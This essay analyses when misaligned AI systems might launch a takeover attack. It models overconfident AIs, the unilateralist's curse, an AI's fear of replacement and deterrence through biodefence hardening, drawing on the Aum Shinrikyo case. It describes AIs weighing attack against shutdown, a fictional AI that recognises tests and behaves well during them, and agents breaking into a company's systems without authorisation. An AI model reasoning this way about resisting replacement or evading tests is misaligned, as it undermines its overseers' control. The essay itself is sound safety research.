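Some individuals at every known level of intelligence sometimes act foolishly, titotal argues. For example, a winner of the Nobel Prize in chemistry became a creationist late in life. An AI could likewise be brilliant at mathematics but no better at geopolitics than a foolish person. These examples show that ability and bad judgement can coexist, but not how often they do, and titotal makes no claim about that.

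titotal simulated 1,000 hostile AIs, each of which guessed how many years it needed to prepare to attack. The right answer was 10, and the guesses averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds were between 8 and 12. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years. With 10 AIs it came after about 7.5 years, and with three it had a reasonable chance of coming on time.

The simulation assumes that the AIs make their guesses independently and never revise them. An AI that thought it needed four years would have four years to notice that it wasn't ready. Some systems might therefore correct their first guess, although most of the AI agents that predicted their own success didn't get better at predicting it as they worked.

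Faster progress can also reverse the result. In another version, titotal spread the AIs over 50 years. The earliest needed a century to prepare and the latest only one year, and the later ones also made much smaller errors. The first attack came from a late system that was ready. The early systems had misjudged their chances, but even their most optimistic estimates of the time they needed were so long that better systems attacked first. The principle fails if AI improves quickly enough compared with the size of the early systems' mistakes. Titotal accepts that it would also fail if a single AI improved itself from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight.

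### One attacker out of 500

The same thing happens when AI systems misjudge their odds of success rather than their timetable. In this illustrative example, an attack has true odds of 0.05 and every system has a threshold of 0.40. Each system's estimate is the true odds plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15.

A system will attack only if it overestimates its odds by more than 0.35, or 2.33 standard deviations. The chance of that is just under 1 per cent. Among N systems with independent errors, the chance that at least one attacks is

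1 − (1 − 0.0098)^N.

That is about 9 per cent for 10 systems, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500. The systems don't need any general tendency towards overconfidence, since their errors average zero. (The model is crude, because more than a third of the estimates fall below zero, but those systems wouldn't attack anyway.)

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) described and named this effect. In one example, a group of scientists has accidentally created a dangerous virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that the most optimistic of them has made a large mistake. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of people's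 errors in judging it, there is about an even chance that at least one person in a group of four will act.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants what is best for all, which would not be true of misaligned AIs. Their arithmetic still applies, because it requires only that each system can act alone and acts on its own estimate. They compare their result to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The auction is the closer comparison for AI because bidders act in their own interest.

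Sensible bidders allow for this problem by bidding less than their own estimate. Similarly, an AI tempted to attack could notice that hundreds of similar systems had apparently held back, and conclude that it was probably the one making the mistake. If all 500 systems allowed for this by requiring believed odds of 0.60 before attacking, the chance of at least one attack would fall from over 99 per cent to about 6 per cent. But a system will make this correction only if it knows that its estimates are unreliable, and the systems with the worst self-knowledge are the least likely to do so.

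Other assumptions matter just as much. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.10, the chance of an attack among 500 systems is about 11 per cent. If instead only one system in a hundred has goals that could lead it to attack, there are five potential attackers and the chance is about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the right values, so we can't use the example to estimate how likely an attack is.

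The example suggests a limit to what hardening can do by itself. Suppose that perfect defences cut the true odds from 0.05 to zero and that the systems' estimates fall by the same amount on average. If their errors are as large as before, there is still about an 85 per cent chance that at least one of the 500 systems attacks. Once the defences are strong, improving them further prevents few attempts. Reducing the systems' errors or giving them a better alternative to attacking would prevent many more.

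### When copies make the same mistake

The 99 per cent figure depends on the 500 systems making independent errors, which AI systems usually don't. A company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. The copies have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, so a false belief in one copy is probably in all of them.

Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, a user called abramdemski argues that even if there were hundreds of leading AI companies, they would train their systems with similar methods and data. When the three companies' models predicted their success on coding tasks, their errors were mostly on the same tasks.

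Suppose each system's error has two parts, one shared by all 500 systems and one specific to that system. In every row of the table, the overall standard deviation is 0.15, and only the shared portion of the error varies. In the middle row, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.12 and the individual part 0.09.

| Errors among 500 systems | Chance that at least one attacks | Average number attacking, if any do |
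|---|---|---|
| Independent | over 99% | 5 |
| Mostly common | 27% | 18 |
| Identical | 1% | 500 |

In every row, about five systems attack on average. Shared errors concentrate the attacks into fewer, larger events. If the errors are identical, there is a 99 per cent chance that no system attacks and a 1 per cent chance that they all attack at once.

A simultaneous attack by 500 systems might also have better odds than an attack by one, because defences that gave a single attacker a 5 per cent chance could be much less effective against hundreds, particularly if the copies could coordinate. A belief that would be false for one system might then be closer to the truth for all of them together.

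Copies are not perfectly alike in practice. In the nuclear decision-making benchmark, models often changed their answers when researchers repeated a question with the options reordered. Real systems therefore probably fall between the first and last rows.

Shared errors are at least easier for developers to detect. If every copy overestimates an attack's chance of success in the same way, testing a few copies could reveal the problem in all of them. With independent errors, developers would have to find the one system in a hundred that was dangerously wrong.

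### Would a skilled attacker be a good judge of its odds?

The argument that a misaligned AI would wait relies on a link between skill at attacking and skill at estimating odds. This link is partly plausible, because a long operation requires choosing between methods at every stage, and a planner that regularly chose methods that didn't work would rarely get far. Planners with the worst judgement would mostly fail early, and many would do little harm.

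But a planner only has to rank its plans well to choose the best one, and it can do that while overrating its chances of success. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did this with unsolved mathematical problems, some of which it went on to solve.

An AI can practise many of the technical parts of a large project, but not predicting how a whole population would respond to a first attack. This is the kind of judgement titotal expects an otherwise brilliant system might lack.

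The link therefore looks weak in today's systems. It may well be stronger in a superintelligence, which by most definitions would be better than people at everything, including forecasting. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about superintelligence while titotal is right about the systems that come before it. They do disagree about how dangerous those earlier systems will be and how much people will learn from them.

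### Fear of replacement

A misaligned AI that waits to attack may lose its chance. Its developers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer system that has different ones. It might also expect another hostile AI to act first.

Suppose, as a simplification, that success is worth 100 to the AI and that both failure and replacement are worth nothing. If it attacks now, it believes its odds are q₁. If it waits a year, they will be q₂, but there is a chance r that somebody replaces it in the meantime. Waiting is better if

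(1 − r)q₂ > q₁.

Suppose a system expects that an attack next year would have a 90 per cent chance of success. If it correctly puts today's chance at 5 per cent, it should wait unless the chance of being replaced before then is above 94 per cent. If it wrongly puts today's chance at 60 per cent, it should attack once the chance of replacement is above about 33 per cent. Fear of replacement is therefore much more dangerous in an overconfident system, because the system thinks it has less to gain from waiting.

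The argument for waiting is strongest when an AI expects to become much more powerful and to keep its goals. Agent-4 meets both conditions because it is designing its own replacement, Agent-5, and can make it serve Agent-4's interests, so it loses nothing when Agent-5 arrives. A system that didn't know how to shape its successor's goals, or whose developers gave the design work to somebody else, would have much less reason to wait.

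AI 2027 admits this in a footnote. It says that escaping would usually leave a misaligned AI worse off, because people would eventually notice, but it lists reasons why the AI might try anyway. Making a successor loyal might be too difficult, which would lower the value of waiting (W). A company racing its rivals might respond to a failed escape with hasty and ineffective fixes, which would make failure less damaging to the AI. Both would lower the attack threshold.

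titotal adds that one attack could set off others. Suppose that several AIs are secretly hostile and one of them attacks and fails. The rest can then expect much closer scrutiny, so waiting suddenly looks worse to all of them. They might attack together even if each had made its own estimate and none had changed its mind about the defences.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the nuclear war games when it faced a deadline, but the other two models barely changed. The prospect of replacement could also make an AI more cautious, since developers may keep a system they trust longer than one they suspect.

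### Telling a mistake from a gamble

It is hard to tell from outside whether an attack was driven by fear of replacement or by a false belief, even when there are real incidents to study. In July 2026, AI agents broke into an outside company's computer systems without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. The published reports discuss the agents' behaviour and apparent motives, but they don't appear to record how likely the agents thought they were to succeed beforehand.

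Without such a record, investigators would have to infer the AI's belief from its attack, and the selection effect makes that inference weak. Among hundreds of systems, one might attack at terrible odds because it made an unusually large error, or because its alternative to attacking was unusually bad. Asking the AI afterwards wouldn't settle the matter if it had a reason to lie.

Investigators could put copies of the same AI back in the situation it had faced and change one thing at a time, which historians of Russia's invasion can't do with the people they study. They might give some copies reliable evidence about the defences and promise others that nobody would replace them. If the copies given evidence stopped attacking, the original attack probably resulted from a false belief about the defences. If only the copies given the promise stopped, the attack was probably a gamble to avoid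 replacement.

The copies would have to believe both what the investigators told them and that the situation was real. In AI 2027, Agent-4 recognises OpenBrain's tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it behaves well in them. A copy that recognised a rerun as a test and behaved well for that reason would not attack, regardless of what it believed about the defences.

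## Deterrence by resilience: whether an AI would know that the defences are strong

In August 2026 two American research groups published plans for protecting the United States against AI-assisted biological attacks. Both regard public health preparedness as a way to deter attackers as well as to save lives. For deterrence to work, would-be attackers have to know how good the preparations are. Both groups had human attackers in mind, but an AI might learn about the defences quite differently.

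### Two plans and the attackers they have in mind

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme for Harvard's Belfer Center that is meant to reduce adversaries' confidence that a biological attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. It recommends nationwide disease monitoring, better methods of tracing the source of an outbreak, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency.

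They present resilience as an alternative to deterrence by denial, which they consider insufficient against disease. But discouraging attackers by limiting the damage they can do is deterrence by denial in Snyder's sense.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues sort attackers into states, organised groups such as terrorists and criminal syndicates, and skilled individuals or small cells. They also list researchers who cause harm by accident, whom nobody can deter. They treat AI as something that helps these people, even when they discuss automated laboratories that could work without human involvement. Their list of threats does not include an AI with goals of its own.

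They expect attacks to become less attractive as the country becomes more resilient. But resilience by itself lowers only the true odds of success (p), not the believed odds (q). The missing step appears in Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of Sherwood-Randall's *Foreign Affairs* article: potential attackers will know that their actions would have only a limited effect. If they did know, belief tracking (λ) would be close to 1.

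The US research organisation RAND (2026) recommends nine measures and intends three of them as deterrents: early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* points out that people usually think of preparedness only as a response. RAND thinks that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but that a well-funded group or a state can get round such barriers. It thinks these attackers are more likely to hold back if an attack would cost them more or if they would probably get caught.

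Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main points, refers to "elevated perceived costs", so RAND does distinguish the actual costs of an attack from those the attacker perceives. The attackers RAND considers are again human. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast about events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, lead author Steph Guerra describes several risks, all of which involve people using AI tools.

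An AI's reasons for restraint would differ from a human attacker's. An attacker that fears punishment loses more from a failed attack if it can be traced, but an AI that already expects its developers to shut it down has little more to lose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that states able to make biological weapons have largely chosen not to, partly for fear of harming their own side. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that the most transmissible pathogens are too uncontrollable to be of any use as weapons. An AI can't catch a disease, although it might need people to run power stations and replace broken chips. Deterring it would therefore depend more on how strong it believes the defences are.

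### When the training text ends

Most of a language model's information comes from text collected before a certain date, its training cut-off. People may then use the model for a year or more. RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build, test and put in place. If a model were trained halfway through that work, its training data would include the plans and the complaints about delays, but not the results.

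A model's knowledge can also be more out of date than its training cut-off suggests. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (*Set the Clock*, 2024) asked models such as Meta's Llama 2 questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2's training text ran to 2022, but its answers mostly dated from earlier years, such as 2019. This is probably because people keep writing about a year long after it has ended, so the training text contains the least about the most recent years.

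Most AI systems in use today can search the web, which should correct many of these errors if they search and accept what they find. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described trying to convince Google's Gemini 3 that it was 2025. The model kept replying that it was 2024 and said the news articles he showed it were fake. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and it accepted the date once he turned the tool on.

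Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied conflicts of this kind in *ClashEval* by giving six models more than 1,200 questions, along with documents in which they had altered the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The models generally relied too much on the documents, and gave up their own correct answer for the document's wrong one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did this less often when the altered answer was more unrealistic, and when they had been more confident in their own answer.

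This is usually sensible, but it would work against a defender who had improved its defences dramatically. A model that had learned that an attack would probably succeed might dismiss a report of a 5 per cent success rate as a mistake, but believe a report of 40 per cent. The models in *ClashEval* are old now, and they answered factual questions about things like drug doses and Olympic records. A newer system planning something as large as an attack would presumably investigate much more thoroughly.

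But investigating the defences could expose an AI that is hiding its intentions. RAND recommends real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and wants companies and governments to share warning signs. If similar monitoring flagged an AI's own questions about biodefence, a misaligned AI might avoid asking them and keep its outdated estimate. Developers could prevent this by putting accurate general information about the defences where a model will read it without asking.

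### What the public record contains

A model trained on up-to-date text could still underestimate the defences if most of that text was about failures. Coller argues in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that the United States needs a permanent programme to develop vaccines and drugs much faster. He also recalls that in 2020 scientists designed a candidate COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and that the country had doses by the end of the year. A reader could conclude from the article that the country is unprepared or that it can respond quickly, but the title supports only the first conclusion.

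Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, a reading list on biological threats, has ten titles, none of which is about a defence that worked. Several are about viruses that AI has designed, and one is a Washington Post story about the US administration racing to prepare for new viruses after cutting biosecurity experts.

These are only two examples, and nobody appears to have counted how much of the text that models learn from describes biodefences as weak. There is probably a lot of it, because outbreaks that officials stop early make little news, and people who want money for biodefence, including supporters of deterrence by resilience, have to explain why the present defences are inadequate.

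For now, the warnings about weak defences are broadly right, and an AI would not be mistaken to agree with Sherwood-Randall and colleagues that the present situation is "offense‑dominant". The danger comes after the defences improve, because the old warnings will still be online and in the training text. An AI that didn't check their dates and allow for their writers' motives might go on believing in weaknesses that had since been fixed, partly because of the warnings.

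### Secrecy and suspicion

Governments keep some of their biodefence work secret, and outsiders have a poor record of guessing what secret biological programmes contain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a study of 44 countries that have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, of which 18 probably never had a programme. The study is about suspected weapons, so it doesn't show whether an AI would overrate or underrate hidden defences.

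An AI might also disbelieve good evidence, suspecting that a reassuring report on biodefence was part of a test or an attempt to influence it.

How far a report should change the AI's estimate depends on how often such reports would appear if the defences were weak. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that hardening has cut its odds of success to 0.05, and an 80 per cent chance that nothing has changed and its odds are still 0.60. Its believed odds are

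q = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.49.

(Setting λ at 0.2 in the earlier worked example gives the same answer, so one way to think of λ is as the chance that the AI gives to the hardening being real.)

The AI then reads a favourable report on the defences. Suppose such a report is ten times as likely if the defences are strong as if they are weak. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the AI's probability that the defences are strong rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and q falls to 0.21. If the attack threshold (q*) is 0.40, the AI does not attack.

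Now suppose officials like to announce good news, so they would issue the report half as often if the defences were weak as if they were strong. The 20 per cent then rises only to 33 per cent, q is 0.42, and the AI attacks. To deter an AI with a threshold of 0.10, the report would have to be more than forty times as likely if the defences were strong as if they were weak.

### Whether to conceal or reveal strength

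A defender may have good reasons to hide its strength. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) analyses a crisis in which a strong country would get a better deal if its opponent recognised its strength, but would do better in a war if the opponent underestimated it. In the model, the strong country sometimes pretends to be weak. In autumn 1950, China secretly moved a large army into Korea. The surprise helped it in battle, but the army could not deter the American advance because the Americans had not noticed it.

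Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, ask when governments should disclose secret military capabilities. Disclosure can deter a rival, but it also lets the rival work on countermeasures. They argue that disclosure does less harm when the rival would find it hard to respond, or when the government has other ways of doing the same job. By that reasoning, a government can be open about clean indoor air and stocks of respirators, which lose little of their value when an attacker learns of them. It has more reason to be discreet about exactly what its monitoring covers.

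An illustrative example shows what is at stake. An attack had true odds of 0.60 before the hardening, and the AI knew it. If the government keeps its programme secret, the true odds fall to 0.05, but λ is only 0.2. If it publishes details, it gives away enough to leave the true odds at 0.10, but λ rises to 0.8. The believed odds are then

secret: q = 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.49

published: q = 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.20.

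| Policy | True odds (p) | Believed odds (q) | AI with a threshold of 0.40 | AI with a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.05 | 0.49 | attacks | attacks |
| Published | 0.10 | 0.20 | waits | attacks |

Only publication deters an AI that has a tolerable alternative to attacking. Neither policy deters a desperate AI with a threshold of 0.10, and publication doubles that AI's chance of success.

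A government probably wouldn't know which kind of AI it faced. Under secrecy, both kinds attack, and 5 per cent of the attacks succeed. Under publication, only the desperate ones attack, and 10 per cent of their attacks succeed. Publication leads to fewer successful attacks as long as less than half of the potential attackers are desperate. Failed attacks also do harm, which strengthens the case for publication. If a failed attack did a tenth as much harm as a successful one, publication would be the better policy unless more than about 76 per cent of the potential attackers were desperate.

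The published defence would also deter a somewhat overconfident AI. An AI that overestimated its odds by 15 percentage points, as GLM-5.2 did on the harder software tasks, would put them at 0.35 and still wait. But all this assumes that the AI believes most of what the government publishes. If publication raised λ only to 0.3, q would be 0.45, and the government would have weakened its defences without deterring the AI.

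### Making true strength believable

A government can show how strong its defences are overall, without revealing where they are weakest, by publishing how well they did in tests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend regular preparedness exercises, and the published results could include how many days passed before monitors noticed a simulated outbreak.

A government could hold many exercises and publish only the good results, and an AI that suspected this would give those results little weight. The government could address this by announcing each exercise in advance and publishing the overall score whatever it was, and an occasional bad score would make the good ones more convincing.

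Another option is to let outside inspectors examine everything, including the gaps, and publish only their verdict. Inspection is difficult in biological arms control. Tristan Volpe argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection that civilian and military biotechnology are too closely integrated, and too hard to tell apart, for countries to verify agreements easily. Checking defences should be easier, because the government wants the inspectors to see what it has. An AI might still suspect the inspectors of exaggerating to deter it. Inspectors from a rival country would be more convincing, since they would have no reason to overstate American defences, but few governments would show a rival their gaps.

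Developers can also teach a model about the defences directly, through its training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a method that trains a model on many AI-written documents that treat a new claim as true. They then asked the model questions that depended only indirectly on the claim, and challenged its answers. The implanted beliefs often behaved much like ordinary knowledge, though those that contradicted basic facts were often brittle.

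A true account of the defences should last better than an invented claim, because anything the model read later would tend to confirm it. It is less clear whether the model would use the information when it mattered. Nobody appears to have tested whether teaching a model about a defence in this way changes its estimate of how likely it is to overcome that defence.

The method also works only on models whose developers cooperate. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra points out that once developers release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, they can no longer enforce safety controls on it. They would not be able to enforce corrections either, so copies downloaded before the hardening would keep their old beliefs unless somebody retrained them or they looked up newer information.

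### What a bluff would cost

A method that can implant false beliefs would also let a developer teach its models that weak defences are strong. This would be far cheaper than strengthening the defences, and it might deter an attack for a while. But an AI that discovered the deception would have good reason to doubt everything else its developers had told it about the defences, including what was true.

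In the example, the published defence deters an AI with a threshold of 0.40 because λ is 0.8. Suppose the government had exaggerated its defences, claiming that an attack had a 2 per cent chance of success when the real figure was 10 per cent, and the AI found out. If its loss of trust cut λ to 0.3, the AI would put its chance of success at 0.45 and attack, although it would have been deterred if the government had published the real figure.

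An AI would have many chances to learn from budget documents, audits and news reports of ordinary outbreaks that the defences were weaker than claimed. It would have no reason to tell anyone that it had stopped believing the claim, so its developers might go on relying on a deterrent that no longer worked.

False documents could do other damage too. A model that wrongly believed the country was ready for an epidemic might advise hospitals and officials to prepare less. If developers gained a reputation for lying, an AI would also be less likely to believe other things they told it, such as a promise not to replace it if it cooperates.

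A government can withhold the details of gaps in its defences without bluffing, provided that its overall verdict is accurate. But an accurate verdict on today's defences would deter few attackers and might encourage some, which is close to Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to deterrence by denial. The government could wait until its scores were good before publishing any, but it would then have no record of publishing bad scores to make the good ones credible.

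## What failed biological attacks cost: Aum Shinrikyo and a protected population

Some attackers may keep believing they would win, whatever a government publishes about its defences. The harm they do then depends on how often they attack and how much damage each attack causes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made repeated biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody.

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied the cult's weapons programmes with the help of insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the study's first edition in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Japanese investigators were more interested in the cult's chemical weapons, which had killed people, so the best evidence about the biological programme is what members, some of them on death row, remembered many years later.

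### A cult that wanted to bring on the apocalypse

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He predicted an apocalypse, which he and his followers at first planned to avert, then to survive, and finally to hasten. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan.

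Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions were far greater than its abilities. Plasma guns and giant mirrors in space fascinated its members, and several visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to read about machines for causing earthquakes. The biological programme was more realistic. It had money, buildings and a scientist with postgraduate training, though he had no hands-on experience with the kind of organism he was working on.

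Bleek reports no estimate by Asahara of his chances of success, so we have to infer the odds he believed he had (q) from what the cult did. Its tests on animals had shown no effect, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of the product did not fall ill. The cult still attacked several places in early 1990, including two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice the attacks.

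Asahara may not have known how bad the evidence was. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), senior members often exaggerated the progress of their projects to win his favour. Russian intelligence officers did much the same before the invasion of Ukraine. But Aum's senior members worked on the weapons and drove the trucks themselves, so some of them must have known the results.

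### How the cult responded to failure

In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building weapons, but its leaders expected a raid and dismantled their facilities. The biological programme did not restart until 1992. The failed attacks had not interrupted the programme, but an exaggerated fear of the authorities stopped it for a year or more.

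In 1993 the cult tried a different biological agent. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway two years later. When the new agent harmed nobody, the cult went back to the first one and failed again.

Asahara eventually concluded that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the officials had any such plan. But Asahara's suspicion suggests that public warnings had helped to raise his expectations of what biological weapons could do, and they might do the same to an AI.

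The cult had also been working on chemical weapons, and it used these in place of biological ones. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS. Fox News' *Study* reports that the subway attack alone killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. It also cites a finding by Danzig and his team that persistence was the key to the cult's success with sarin. Asahara no longer held his false belief about biological weapons by the time of these attacks, but he still wanted to kill people.

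### A false belief or a cheap gamble

Aum may have launched its biological attacks without any false belief about their chances. The true odds of success (p) were close to zero, but the attack threshold (q*) may have been close to zero too. Nobody noticed the failures, so a failed attack left the cult about as well off as waiting would have. Suppose Asahara valued success at 100, waiting at 40 and an unnoticed failure at 39. His threshold would then be (40 − 39)/(100 − 39), or less than 0.02, so he could have known that an attack had a 2 per cent chance of working and still have thought it worth trying.

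Bleek's account supports both explanations, and probably both contributed. Subordinates who exaggerated their progress would have given Asahara a false belief, but Bleek also says that the lack of consequences for the cult's earlier actions emboldened it.

If the authorities had traced the first attack to the cult, failure would have left the cult far worse off. Lowering the value of a failure from 39 to 0 raises the threshold to 0.40. Early detection and attribution can therefore deter an attacker that knows its odds are poor, as well as help contain an outbreak.

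### What a more able attacker would have done

Aum's biological attacks failed because of the cult's own shortcomings. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful form of either agent, and that several other weaknesses would have made the attacks fail even if it had. Public health measures played no part, so the case isn't evidence of how well they work.

The true odds of success can be split into two parts. Let a be the chance that the attacker does everything right, and b the chance that the defences then fail to stop the attack, so that

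p = a × b.

These numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose Aum had a 1 per cent chance of doing everything right (a = 0.01) and an unprotected city had a 75 per cent chance of failing to stop a competent attack (b = 0.75). The cult's chance of success was then 0.0075. A much abler group with a = 0.80 would have had a chance of 0.60. If hardening cuts b to 0.0625, the abler group's chance falls to 0.05 and Aum's falls to about 0.0006. Hardening therefore makes little practical difference against an attacker like Aum but a large one against a competent group.

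A more capable cult with Asahara's confidence would mostly have been right in the Tokyo of 1993. Its confidence would have been false only if the city had been well protected. The researcher Hiromi Murakami told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that Aum would have killed far more people if the cult had been a bit more competent and Japan a bit less lucky. Bleek likewise warns that future groups may be less inept, and that a failed attack may be a sign that a more successful one is coming.

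### The four pillars

The most ambitious plan for protecting a population comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme of the funder Open Philanthropy. It is meant for pandemics so severe that society might collapse before anyone developed a vaccine. He explained it in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and a written version, *The Four Pillars*, followed in October.

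The first pillar is the reusable rubber or silicone respirator, which filters out about 99 per cent of particles. If two people who meet are both wearing respirators that also filter exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 gets through both. A respirator can last ten to twenty years in storage, and its filters can be worn for six months before they need replacing. The written plan cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. These people would get respirators first.

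The second pillar is buildings where people can safely take off their respirators. In an ordinary pandemic, staying at home and filtering the air might be enough. If an organism could survive outdoors, people would need much cleaner indoor air, and the plan suggests ultraviolet light, disinfecting vapours and filters made from household materials. Snyder-Beattie says one such vapour reduced airborne germs by a factor of up to 10,000 in closed rooms, but he expects a factor of about 30 in a real building, where air leaks in and out.

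The third pillar is detection: laboratories would routinely sequence the genetic material in sewage and other samples to find new diseases before many people fell ill. The fourth is medical countermeasures. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and even the international goal of 100 days would be too slow for a disease that spread across a country in six weeks. The other pillars are meant to keep people alive until countermeasures are ready.

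| Pillar | Goal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Respirators for 30 million critical US workers, within 24 hours | Under $500 million |
| Protected buildings | Instructions that let ordinary people make a building safe within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Recognising a new disease about a month before most people would catch it | Under $100 million a year |
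| Medical countermeasures | Vaccines and drugs designed once the disease is known | No estimate |

According to the written plan, the first three pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The respirator budget is optimistic, because $500 million for 30 million respirators is less than $17 each, and current prices are $20 to $80, according to the plan. However, some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5, and Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident of getting the price down to $10. Even at $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion, a sum compared in the plan to the price of one B-2 bomber.

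### Does defence have the advantage?

Many people in biosecurity think that disease favours the attacker. Snyder-Beattie agrees that the attacker has the advantage on cost, and estimates that a vaccine stockpile can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the threat it is meant to counter. But he thinks it matters more whether a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people. He argues that this is possible against disease, whereas before missile defence no amount of money could have protected a city against nuclear weapons.

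He asks us to imagine ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker can infect the first person, and the defender may be unable to save them but can build a wall between that box and the rest. Germs can't get through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and disinfectants destroy them. These defences work whichever germ the attacker chooses, so the defender doesn't have to guess which it will be.

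He is less sure about medicine. Anything that copies itself must take in and process material, so there should always be some molecule that would block this. The defender can choose that molecule after seeing the threat. He calls this speculative and doesn't expect the technology during the plan.

The interviewer objected that masks had not stopped COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie replied that there were too few good masks, and that the disease killed many people but wasn't deadly enough to make everyone do whatever was needed to stop it. He suspects that countries might have contained it if it had been much deadlier. The interviewer also doubted that four ambitious programmes would all work at once. Snyder-Beattie said that most threats wouldn't require all four.

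The weaknesses he lists himself are more damaging. Much of the plan has not been put into practice, and people make mistakes. He hadn't yet worn a respirator for a full working week. Respirators make talking harder, and moisture collects inside them. The plan would be harder to carry out if a nuclear war or the loss of crops happened at the same time, or if an AI used cyberattacks or drones alongside disease.

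The physical argument is strong, because a filter that stops particles of a given size stops them regardless of who made them. But it shows only that a population could protect itself, not that it would. Ouagrham-Gormley's list of what a credible defence needs included coordination at every level of government and a public willing to cooperate, and a stockpile provides neither.

### What existed in late 2026

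Some of these defences already exist. The United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population after the attacks of September 2001. Finland and Switzerland have room for all their citizens in shelters designed to keep out biological and chemical agents, though *The Four Pillars* estimates that these shelters would cover only about 0.2 per cent of the world's people.

Most of the rest was at an early stage when Snyder-Beattie described it. He knew of no large government order for reusable respirators apart from one by the US Department of Defense. The sewage-monitoring project covered more than 20 sites, and he expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new disease before 1 per cent of the population had caught it. The plan's target is 0.1 per cent. If cases double every three days, detection at 1 per cent leaves about 17 days before half the population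 is infected, and detection at 0.1 per cent leaves about 27.

For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting funding by about 36 per cent for BARDA, the US agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, and by half for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts, and BARDA's budget rose slightly. But the health secretary withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can design fastest. BARDA had also helped pay for the respirator that Snyder-Beattie showed his interviewer.

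In August 2026, RAND and Sherwood-Randall et al. were still recommending building nationwide monitoring and a faster response. An AI that judged American biodefences weak in late 2026 would therefore still have been broadly correct.

### How hardening slows an epidemic

Suppose each person who catches a disease infects six others on average. If hardening cuts transmission by 70 per cent, that number falls to 1.8, and if it cuts transmission by 85 per cent, it falls to 0.9. The table shows an outbreak that starts with 100 cases through five generations, where a generation is everyone infected by the one before.

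| Generation | No hardening (6 each) | Transmission cut by 70% (1.8 each) | Transmission cut by 85% (0.9 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 600 | 180 | 90 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 324 | 81 |
| 3 | 21,600 | 583 | 73 |
| 4 | 129,600 | 1,050 | 66 |
| 5 | 777,600 | 1,890 | 59 |
| Total | 933,100 | 4,127 | 469 |

Either level of hardening prevents more than 99 per cent of the cases in the first five generations. But at an average of 1.8 new infections per case, the outbreak keeps growing and the tenth generation alone has about 36,000 cases, while at 0.9 it dies out after about 1,000 cases in all. A cut of five sixths, or about 83 per cent, brings the average down to one new infection per case, the threshold between growth and decline.

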